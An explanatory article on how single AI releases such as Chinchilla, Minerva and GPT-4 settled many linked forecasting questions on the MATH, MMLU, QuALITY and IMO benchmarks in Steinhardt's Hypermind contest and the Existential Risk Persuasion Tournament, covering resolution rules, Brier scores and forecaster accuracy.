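# Single AI breakthroughs that settled many forecasting questions at once

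## How can one AI result settle several forecasting questions?

Forecasting tournaments on artificial intelligence collect dated, numerical predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, and score the forecasters once the results are in. Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened one in August 2021, with yearly deadlines from June 2022 to June 2025. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast and how they could do it better, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 172 questions on AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and related matters. The AI questions in such tournaments are often linked, because one new model can settle many of them at once. A forecaster who failed to foresee that model then gets many answers wrong for the same reason.

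### What a forecasting question looks like

A forecasting question specifies a quantity, a date, and a rule for determining the answer. Officially settling the question under that rule is called resolution. In Steinhardt's contest, the quantity was usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test AI systems. In the 2023 round, the answer was the highest accuracy that anyone had credibly claimed for any machine-learning system by 30 June 2023 (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). This figure is called the state of the art on the benchmark at that date.

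Questions of this kind have numerical answers, and forecasters respond with a probability distribution over the possible scores. That distribution gives a credible interval, a range that the forecaster believes contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Other questions have yes-or-no answers. On Manifold, where users trade in play money, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* could resolve to yes for the 2025 contest only if the AI kept to the human time limits, did not search the internet, and had a result published within a month of the event. The XPT instead asked in which year an AI would win gold at the olympiad.

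### The tests

MATH is one of four tests that recur in these tournaments. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The system must produce the final answer itself, and a program checks it for an exact match. The best language model at the time got 6.9% right. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. The paper extended the trend in model size and estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to reach even 40%. GPT-3, among the largest models of the day, had about 10^11. The paper concluded that large gains would have to come from new algorithms. In June 2022 a model scored 50.3%.

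MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge of a much wider range of subjects. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) compiled 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, relying partly on educated guesses where they lacked exam statistics.

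*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a reading test that pairs 6,737 multiple-choice questions with stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some readers had 45 seconds per question, and the questions that most of them got wrong, about half of the total, formed the hard set. The best system in the original paper scored 55.4% on the whole test, against 93.5% for people who had time to read the text.

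The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students and was not meant as an AI benchmark. Contestants write proofs for six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three, and judges mark each proof out of seven points. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* calls medals "a fickle metric" because the cut-off for gold changes from year to year with the human contestants' results, and problems that are hard for humans may happen to suit an AI.

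### Forecasters and their scores

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the XPT. Superforecasters are generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The word comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject and don't need a forecasting record.

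Organisers often score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

The likelihood ratio compares two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the XPT gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-level IMO performance that AI systems achieved in July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. The ratio is 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7 in the experts' favour. Brier scores calculated from the same figures are 0.95 and 0.84, which look much closer together. When an unlikely event such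 as a breakthrough happens, squared errors barely distinguish one small probability from another.

### How one release reaches many questions

The state of the art on a benchmark is the highest score so far, so once a system scores 50%, the record on every later date is at least 50%. One large jump therefore counts towards every later deadline, and it can exceed a forecast long before the date it was made for. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had expected 63.4% on MMLU by June 2023. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model named Chinchilla, reported 67.6% in March 2022, fifteen months earlier.

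The maximum runs only over results that count, however, and people disagree about which do. Soon after the June 2023 deadline a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for GPT-4 with a tool that let it write and run programs. The official figure for June was 69.6%. In the comments under Steinhardt's post, someone who had helped to gather the human scores for MATH objected to results of this kind, since the human test-takers had worked without calculators and a short program can simply try a thousand candidate answers. Another commenter saw nothing in the wording of the Metaculus question to exclude it. (Metaculus is a public forecasting site.)

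A system that scores above 50% on a benchmark has also passed 20%, 30% and 40%, so one score can answer every question with a lower threshold. For example, Manifold has two questions about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. The first is *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028*, and the second is *Will AI achieve 95% or higher score*, with a deadline at the start of 2030. A valid score of 95% before 2028 would answer both with a yes. A score of 90% in 2027 would answer only the first, and a score of 95% in 2029 would meet the second question's threshold after the first had closed.

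Developers also run the same model on many benchmarks. Steinhardt explains that GPT-4 was behind the June 2023 records on both MMLU and MATH. It set the MMLU record of 86.4% without further training, using five worked examples in the prompt. For the MATH record, researchers first trained it further on solutions to mathematics problems. Even with hindsight, Steinhardt did not think it obvious that GPT-4 would come out in time and that somebody would also do this extra work. A stronger base model made a MATH record more likely but was not enough by itself to set one.

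Methods developed for one model can also be used in others, so a forecaster can sometimes predict a result before anyone has built the system. In July 2022, Steinhardt estimated that combining Chinchilla with the techniques of Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematical text, would raise the MMLU score to 74.2%. For that reason alone, he thought the contest's median forecast of 72.5% for June 2023 was too low.

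Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of six problems at the 2025 IMO. The identical scores are uncertain evidence that rival laboratories advanced together, because they owe something to the choice of problems as well as to shared methods. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that a US team coach rated the five solved problems easy to medium and the sixth among the hardest since 2000, so any system of roughly the right strength would have stopped at the same point. Harmonic's system, which writes formal proofs that a computer can check, also solved the same five.

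Finally, several platforms host questions about the same event. Hypermind (the platform that hosted Steinhardt's contest), Metaculus and the XPT all took forecasts on MATH and MMLU. Metaculus also has more than one question on MATH. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* covers a series of dates, and *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) covers the record by 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. The forecasters overlap too. One commenter on Steinhardt's post had entered both Hypermind and the XPT, but skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did.

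One AI result may not settle similar questions on different platforms if their resolution criteria differ. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) accepts only open-source systems, so the gold-level results of July 2025 did not close it. Before that contest, a trader on Manifold noticed that the probability of an AI gold was about 30% on real-money markets and near 70% on Manifold. Another guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source winner, which would mean the two prices were for different events.

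### Twelve questions, one release

A hypothetical example shows how the running maximum and the nested thresholds work together. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 10%, and a tournament asks twelve questions: whether the record will reach 20%, 30% and 40% by the end of each of the next four years. In the first year, a laboratory publishes a model that scores 50%. All twelve questions are now certain to resolve yes, nine of them at least a year before their deadlines. That model is the settling release, meaning the release whose result decides how a question resolves.

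If M(d) is the highest valid score published by date d, the question "will the record reach T by date d?" resolves yes exactly when M(d) ≥ T. A release that scores s at time t therefore guarantees a yes on every question with T ≤ s and d ≥ t. The number of these questions is the number of thresholds the release clears times the number of deadlines that have not passed, which in the example is 3 × 4 = 12. Had the model come in year two and scored 35%, it would have settled 2 × 3 = 6. The three questions for year one would already have resolved no, and the three remaining questions, with the 40% threshold, would have stayed open.

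How badly a forecaster scores on the twelve questions depends on what else they expected. Someone who thought only a sudden leap in year one could pass any of the thresholds, and gave that leap a 10% chance, would have to answer 10% twelve times, for a Brier score of 0.81 on each question. Anyone who treated the questions as independent would conclude that a one-in-a-trillion event (0.1 to the twelfth power) had occurred, when it was a single one-in-ten event. A forecaster who also expected slow, steady progress would have put perhaps 60% on reaching 20% by year four, and would score much better on that question. Scores also depend on whether forecasters can revise their answers. Once the release that settles the questions is out, anyone can raise their remaining forecasts to nearly 100%, so the surprise affects only forecasts made before it. XPT participants stopped updating on 31 October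 2022, so their forecasts stayed the same after every later release.

In the strict case, release A makes outcome B certain. In most real cases, A only raises the probability of B, say from 30% to 60%. Steinhardt's questions were mostly of this looser kind because they asked for an exact score. The 50.3% on MATH in June 2022 settled the answer for that month, but it only set a minimum for June 2023. Similarly, a leap in mathematics makes a leap in reading more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In both the strict and loose cases, the release is a shared surprise, an unexpected event that moves the outcomes of several questions in the same direction.

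### Two questions about skill

People use such episodes to judge whether forecasters as a group were well calibrated, meaning that things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten, and whether some forecasters were better than others. A single result can bear on one judgement without the other. If everyone gives an outcome 5% and it happens, the group looks too cautious, but the likelihood ratio between any two forecasters is 1, so the result doesn't favor either of them. If half of them gave 20% and the other half 2%, the result favors the first half by a ratio of 10, although both halves thought the outcome unlikely. A surprise shared by several questions distorts both judgements by making one event look like many. The group's error seems to recur on each question, and so does the lead of whoever happened to expect the release.

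## What happened to the MATH and MMLU forecasts in the contest begun in 2021?

Steinhardt's contest ran on Hypermind under the name Arising Intelligence and took entries until the end of September 2021. It covered four benchmarks, with a deadline on 30 June each year. Besides MATH and MMLU, these were Something Something v2, in which a system recognises what happens in short videos, and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10, in which it classifies small pictures altered slightly to fool it. Two more questions were about how much computing power countries and organisations would use.

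Each of the six questions carried $5,000 in prizes, and later deadlines paid more. Of the $30,000 total, $3,000 was for 2022 and $12,000 for 2025. Participants entered a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check the crowd's credible intervals as well as its central forecasts.

The MATH forecasts looked bold at the time. The best system scored 6.9%, and the crowd expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025.

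### Results in June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals. On MATH, the crowd had expected the record to rise by 5.8 points in the first round, but it rose by 43.4. The other two results were towards the edges of the forecast distributions, where forecasters had put some probability.

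Steinhardt found the CIFAR-10 result somewhat worrying because the only benchmark that measured a safety property was also the only one where progress fell short of the forecast. A single shortfall of 3.8 points is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it does show that the crowd didn't underestimate progress on every benchmark.

### Two releases, three months apart

Different releases settled the MATH and MMLU forecasts in 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla set the MMLU record on 29 March, and Google's Minerva set the MATH record on 30 June.

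Chinchilla came from DeepMind's research into how best to use a fixed amount of computing power for training. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the researchers trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Most large models at the time had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took the same amount of computation to train and scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU. A forecaster who only extrapolated the growth in computing power would have had no reason to expect that gain.

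The crowd's MMLU forecast was already too low before Chinchilla. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) lists Gopher at 60.0% on 8 December 2021, about ten weeks after entries closed. The crowd had expected 57.1% for June 2022. With Gopher alone, the forecast would have been 2.9 points too low, a smaller miss than the one on CIFAR-10. Chinchilla added another 7.5 points to the error.

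Minerva started from PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. The team trained it further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages, keeping the mathematical notation that standard text cleaning often removes (Dyer and Gur-Ari, *Minerva*, 2022). For the test, the researchers showed the model a few worked examples, had it write many step-by-step solutions to each problem, and took the most common final answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that Minerva solved 33.6% of the problems with a single attempt at each and 50.3% with this vote. Even the single-attempt score was 20.9 points above the crowd's forecast. Minerva used no calculator or other tool, although Dyer and Gur-Ari say many people had believed that such problems would require outside tools, new model designs or a deeper change of approach.

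The two surprises had largely separate technical causes. By the standard of the Chinchilla research, Minerva's base model, PaLM, had far too little training text for its size, so Minerva's results did not depend on DeepMind's finding. Chinchilla had no extra training in mathematics. But Minerva and Chinchilla both came out of the rush of work on language models that followed GPT-3, and a forecaster who had foreseen that rush would have predicted higher scores on both benchmarks. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, writes in *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he underestimated how many easy improvements this surge of interest would bring, and he counts this as a mistake on both.

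The tests also overlap, since 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects cover science and mathematics. Minerva scored 75.0% on those subjects and Chinchilla 54.9%. Steinhardt estimated that a model combining the two would score 74.2% on MMLU, by adding Minerva's advantage on those subjects to the record of 67.5% (67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57). Nobody had built such a model by the deadline, so Minerva's methods did not affect the MMLU outcome that year.

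### One day earlier

Google announced Minerva on the day the MATH question resolved, which Steinhardt heard was a coincidence. The published record on 29 June was 6.9%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high. With Minerva's result, the forecast was 37.6 points too low.

The ranking of forecasters would probably have changed too. Lifland had written in 2021 that he expected slower progress than the crowd did on every question about the speed of AI progress, and Steinhardt had also thought the crowd's MATH forecasts were high. Both would have looked like better judges than the crowd on 29 June, but they looked worse than the crowd a day later.

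However, the published record understated what existing models could do. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the Minerva paper, also reports a MATH score of 19.1% for davinci-002, a model that OpenAI already offered to the public. The contest counted only scores that had been reported in a paper or officially announced by a laboratory. If anyone had run and published this test a few weeks earlier, the record on 29 June would have been 19.1% and the crowd's forecast would have been 6.4 points too low. The forecast was almost exactly halfway between the published record and davinci-002's score, which is a respectable result for a question about the state of the field just before Minerva.

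An earlier deadline would have helped the crowd only on the 2022 question. The 2021 forecasts for June 2023 and June 2024 were 21% and 31%. Minerva's score exceeded both and was within two points of the forecast for June 2025.

### Were the forecasters just bad at this?

Steinhardt considered several reasons why the contest might have drawn poor forecasts. The prizes were small. He estimated that 60 to 70 people shared each pool, which works out at about $80 per person for a benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some credible intervals may have been narrower than the forecasters wanted. The participants may also have lacked the right skills, since such forecasters more often deal with geopolitics.

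Lifland's entries offer some evidence about how much the interface's limit on the width of forecasts mattered. He is a generalist forecaster with a strong record elsewhere, and he had posted his contest forecasts publicly. On MATH, he had not reached the maximum width. With a more flexible tool he would have put more weight on high scores, but he thought it 90% likely that the result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile, the score he gave the result a 95% chance of falling below. On MMLU the limit may have mattered. In his notes at the time he wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of a distribution's width). He later gave a 40% chance that, without the limit, the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's. The interface could therefore explain the miss on MMLU, but it is a poor explanation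 for the one on MATH.

To avoid the problems of pay and selection, Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. He paid them about $2,500, and they used software that accepts any shape of distribution. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was near the 75th percentile of their forecast for the MATH record in 2026, which means they gave a higher score only about a 25% chance by then. Because the record can only rise, to be consistent they could have given it at most about a 25% chance of reaching 50.3% by 2022. Steinhardt presumes they would have given a much lower figure for 2022, but their 2026 forecast doesn't show how much lower.

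Samotsvety's median for 2026 must also have been below 50.3%, whereas the Hypermind crowd had expected 52% for 2025. The team Steinhardt picked and paid well therefore expected slower progress on MATH than the crowd he worried about. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecast and the team's are not fully independent.

Steinhardt's own expectations were even lower. When the crowd's forecasts came in, he wrote that he wasn't sure the top end of his range for 2025 would have included 50%. He guessed that the crowd was right and he was wrong, and said he now expected faster progress. He never registered a numerical forecast for 2022, so his expectations for that year can't be scored.

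Steinhardt inferred from his own case that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He considered himself somewhat more optimistic about progress than his colleagues, and some of his students thought he was much more optimistic. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. This evidence is impressionistic and anecdotal, and Steinhardt acknowledged that no researchers had registered forecasts that could confirm it. He later thought that the Hypermind participants had been either weak on AI questions or not trying hard enough, but he repeated that the AI-focused forecasters he had used as a check were surprised too.

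A badly wrong forecast did little harm to a contestant's rank, since nearly everyone had also been wrong. Lifland writes in *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he came 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly above average, despite getting two questions badly wrong.

Lifland also moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, and thought he had paid too little attention to how fast scores tend to rise on new language benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. The rise on MATH was similar, and a forecaster could have looked up the LAMBADA scores in 2021. Such misses don't necessarily show a general bias, and Lifland cautioned against reading too much into a few data points.

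### The 2023 round

After seeing Minerva, forecasters could enter new forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt posted his own on 17 July 2022, and Metaculus now had matching questions. Hypermind took forecasts until 14 August, so its participants could read his post before finalizing theirs.

| Median forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 21% | 63.4% |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
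| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | 83% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a reader's comment under *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Steinhardt found it a little awkward to both forecast MATH results and judge any ambiguous ones, but he expected few disputes.

This time both outcomes came from one model, GPT-4. OpenAI researchers set the MATH record with a fine-tuned version, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt guesses where the gain of roughly 18 points on MATH came from. He credits 4 points to a better balance between model size and training text, 5 to GPT-4 being larger than Minerva, and 2 to its having more training data. He attributes another 8 to the researchers training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and subtracts 1 because it was trained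 on less mathematical text than Minerva. By his estimate, GPT-4 itself contributed 11 of the 18 points and the researchers' extra work mattered nearly as much, but OpenAI had published too little about the model for outsiders to check these numbers.

The contest's rules also affected the MATH outcome. The same researchers had a better way of choosing among sampled answers, which added about 10 points, but it relied on training data that the contest did not allow. If it had counted, the outcome would have been near 80% and every median in the table would have been too low.

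Steinhardt ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself and put Hypermind last. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He thought Hypermind's MATH forecast was better than his own, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the outcome. But Hypermind's MMLU forecast was 13.9 points too low, and the outcome was far outside its distribution.

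Steinhardt and Metaculus were about equally accurate, with median forecasts that missed by a total of 7.8 points each across the two benchmarks. Steinhardt was off by 3.4 points on MATH and 4.4 on MMLU, and Metaculus by 4.4 on MATH and 3.4 on MMLU. Their forecasts weren't independent. Steinhardt's first median for MATH was 71%, which was closer to the actual result, but he raised it to 73% after looking at the Metaculus forecast.

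A commenter who had taken part on Hypermind asked whether its 2023 numbers still included 2021 forecasts that people had never updated. Such forecasts could explain some of the shortfall on MMLU. The commenter also suspected that Hypermind's display of the current record led less informed participants to forecast too close to it.

Hypermind's poor result on MMLU was also partly due to GPT-4. In October 2022 another Google model, Flan-PaLM, scored 75.2%. If that had still been the record in June 2023, Hypermind's median would have been 2.7 points too low, while Steinhardt's would have been 6.8 points too high and the Metaculus median 7.8 points too high. Other laboratories released models in the spring of 2023, so the record without GPT-4 would probably have been somewhat higher than 75.2%. Even so, the accuracy ranking of the three medians could easily have been reversed. Steinhardt's distribution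 allowed for either outcome, since it gave an 18% chance to a score below 74%.

GPT-4 also appeared shortly before one forecaster conceded a public bet. In April 2022 Matthew Barnett, who wrote a Metaculus question on the MATH record, and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, to arrive soon. High scores on MATH and MMLU were among the milestones that would count against the pair. Barnett conceded in March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release. He had not yet lost under the terms but thought he very likely would. The timing suggests that GPT-4 played a part, though Minerva, also released after he made the offer, had gone against him too.

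### Checking the reasoning as well as the numbers

Steinhardt stressed that two results are very few, but gave another reason for some confidence in his forecasts. He had published his reasoning in advance, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons.

The forecasts came from a one-hour exercise with his research group. For MATH, he began with the rise from 6.9% to 50.3%, which he put at about 2.9 points a month. Continuing at that rate would have given 85.1% by June 2023. But the published record had risen in a single jump, and progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early leap, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. He then considered specific improvements someone might make to Minerva, such as better ways to pick an answer from many attempts, and again arrived at about 71%.

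Steinhardt also allowed for a year with little progress. By his count, laboratories had released six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such releases arrive at random at a steady average rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers aimed at mathematics he assumed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither a new model nor a new paper would be 0.18 × 0.33, or 6%. Steinhardt thought that a quiet year for one would probably be a quiet year for the other, and that a new language model might come out without anyone testing it fully on MATH. He settled on 12%, and his explanation is a rare written record of how a forecaster adjusted an estimate for a shared cause.

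For MMLU he relied more on past trends, because progress had been steadier. He estimated an average gain of 1.2 points a month and assumed progress would continue at 75% of that pace, which would add 10.8 points over the year. He added this to the 74.2% he thought existing methods could already reach and got 85%. He then set his median lower, at 82%, to allow for the chance that nobody would release a better model.

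A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he judged his MATH reasoning good but not great. Most of the improvements he listed had happened, and they were about as large as he expected. But he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and he had not considered that a new system might be worse than the old one in some respect. For example, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, while Minerva had used 26 billion. On MMLU, he had correctly predicted that progress would come mainly from scaling up. He had also expected better step-by-step prompting to help, but the record score was achieved without it.

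This kind of check can draw on about a dozen separate claims, while the scores alone provide two. Its weaknesses are that Steinhardt was judging his own predictions after he knew the results, and that for MATH he was comparing them with his own estimate of what had caused the gain. Still, a forecaster with a less accurate picture of GPT-4 could have given the same medians and received the same scores, and only the written reasons would distinguish the two forecasters.

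### The last two deadlines

The outcomes for 2024 and 2025 are less well documented. The Metaculus version of the MATH question closed on 29 June 2025 and was due to resolve by the end of August, but Metaculus still listed it as unresolved in October.

Other records give a fairly clear idea of the MATH results. *AI's bewildering rate of change* (2024), a blog post from 11 July 2024, puts AI above 90% on the benchmark but doesn't name a system. If the 94.8% score that settled Barnett's Metaculus question also met the contest's rules, the result for June 2025 was at least that high. The crowd of 2021 had expected 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. On these figures, it was nearly 60 points too low for 2024 and at least 42.8 points too low for 2025. In July 2022, after Minerva's result, Metaculus forecasters had medians of 83% and 88%, about 7 points too low for each date. Seeing that one release had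 removed most of the error from forecasts two and three years ahead.

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, so the best score by each of the two forecast dates was at least that high. The Metaculus medians from July 2022 were 88% for 2024 and 93% for 2025. Even perfect scores would have exceeded them by only 12 and 7 points, so no later model could have beaten these forecasts by as much as Minerva beat the crowd's forecast from 2021.

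## How did AI breakthroughs affect the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament?

When Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, a second set of forecasters was already predicting results on MATH and MMLU. They were taking part in the XPT, which had opened that month with 169 participants and ran until the end of October. The tournament mainly concerned the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a large part of humanity. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored any time soon, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked shorter-term questions, partly to learn whether people who are accurate about the next few years have distinctive views about the long run.

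### Alone, then in groups

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and domain experts into separate online groups, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and revision. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

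Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope behind this design, which was that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring practice at prediction, and together they would reach good shared estimates. They mostly failed to agree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, and that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Because the two groups' views remained different, comparing their accuracy still makes sense. But people in the same group read the same arguments, so the views of 80 superforecasters are not 80 independent opinions.

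*The Returns to Science* gives the number of tournament questions as 59, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives 172. The difference probably comes from questions with several dates or parts. For example, participants forecast the MATH record for both 2024 and 2030. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had known outcomes, which the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers (September 2025).

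### A new record during the first stage

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt compared the tournament's first forecasts with its last. The median first-stage forecast dates from about July 2022 and the median final one from about October, so Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH came out while many participants were making their first forecasts.

In the first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% two years later, in 2024, although the model Minerva had already come within five points of that score or was about to. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt thought the experts might have heard about Minerva in time, and that some superforecasters might have run out of time in the first stage. He still took the superforecasters' low figure as a sign that they had poor intuitions about the subject.

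People who work in a field have the advantage of hearing about new papers within days. Predicting a paper is a different skill, and the first-stage gap is not evidence that the experts had that skill. The 2021 Hypermind forecasts and Steinhardt's own expectations suggest that few people, whatever their background, would have predicted Minerva.

By October the news had reached everyone, and the superforecasters had raised their forecasts. The AI experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt independently gave almost the same median, 80.7%, but a 95th percentile of 97.5%. He attributed his wider range to practice, since most novices make such intervals too narrow.

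Some participants revised their forecasts with the Hypermind contest in mind. One cited Steinhardt's write-up of its first results and concluded: "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" The XPT's final forecasts therefore contain a correction for the Hypermind crowd's mistake. The tournament closed in October 2022, so participants could learn from that mistake before finalizing their forecasts. Had it closed in May, its MATH forecasts would probably have failed as badly as Hypermind's, and for the same reason. Either way, it would be a mistake to count the two contests as separate tests of forecasters.

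### What the forecasters gave to the outcomes

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH record | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU record | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY record | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute. The averages in the last row are simple means of the four rows above, so each outcome has the same weight, even if some are closely related.

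These probabilities were derived from participants' forecasts. On at least some of the numerical questions, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. To turn these into a probability, one fits a curve through the five points and calculates the chance it assigns to the result. For a test score, which can take almost any value, the natural choice is the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. For the olympiad, participants forecast a year, so the equivalent is the chance they gave to a gold medal by 2025. In its summary, the institute reports the probabilities but not the curve it fitted or how it combined individual forecasts into a group figure.

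A rough calculation supports the "at least as high" reading. If the institute used the same experts as Steinhardt, their final MATH forecast had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. A bell curve through those two points gives a 21.4% chance of a score above about 87%. A straight line between them gives the same chance of a score above about 89.5%. Both scores are close to the mid-2024 record, which a blog post put above 90%.

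The 9.3% for superforecasters also suggests that the table uses their later forecasts. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance to scores above 55%, a level the record had passed by June 2023. They would have given an outcome in the high 80s much less than 5% in July 2022. The table therefore shows how surprised they were after correcting for Minerva and doesn't include the error that Minerva exposed.

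On this reading, the results on the three language benchmarks only mildly surprised the experts. The QuALITY result was close to their median. The MATH and MMLU results were around their 75th percentile, and a well-calibrated forecaster expects one result in four to be at least that high. Superforecasters were further off, but the MATH and MMLU results seem to have been just below their 95th percentile.

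That is better than Steinhardt had expected of them. In August 2023, before the 2024 outcomes were known, he used the Metaculus forecasts of the time in their place. These gave about a 25% chance that the result on MATH would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and about a 50% chance for MMLU. The chances of passing the experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. He therefore ranked the experts above the superforecasters, and the later figures agree with that order.

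Only the olympiad gold fell outside the superforecasters' 90% interval, since they gave it less than a 5% chance. The experts gave it 8.6%, which put it just inside their interval. In 2022, the results on both MATH and MMLU had fallen outside the Hypermind crowd's 90% intervals. The forecasters who answered after Minerva came out were still too low, but by much less.

### Which releases were behind them

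MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test what a system can do with written text, so developers can run one language model on all three. GPT-4 set records on two of them in the first half of 2023. It scored 86.4% on MMLU in March, less than five months after the XPT forecasts closed, so the record for 2024 could not be lower than that. A fine-tuned version raised the MATH record to 69.6%.

The institute's summary does not name the models that held the records in 2024, and a later system must have overtaken GPT-4 on MATH if the record passed 90%. GPT-4 may therefore not strictly be the release that settled either question. It still accounted for most of the progress on MMLU, where it left at most 13.6 points to gain, and for a good part of the progress on MATH. A forecaster who had expected a model that strong to arrive in early 2023 would have raised both forecasts.

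QuALITY is less closely connected to the other two benchmarks, since a system can become better at competition mathematics without becoming better at reading 5,000 tokens of fiction. But a stronger general model helps with both, which is enough to make the forecasting errors on all three benchmarks tend to be in the same direction. Both groups found the QuALITY outcome the least surprising of the three.

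Participants also answered questions about the causes of progress, such as how cheap computing power would become and how much developers would spend on the most expensive training run. The Forecasting Research Institute used the answers as inputs to researcher Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power for transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the world economy. When the institute published these results, the estimate of computing power per dollar was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. Their forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was also already wrong, and it must have been too low because a spending record can only go up.

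The errors in the spending and benchmark forecasts were partly linked. Steinhardt credited some of GPT-4's gain on MATH to its size, and larger models cost more to train. A forecaster who expected laboratories to spend little on training would have had good reason to expect slow benchmark progress too, so one mistaken belief could cause errors on all of these questions.

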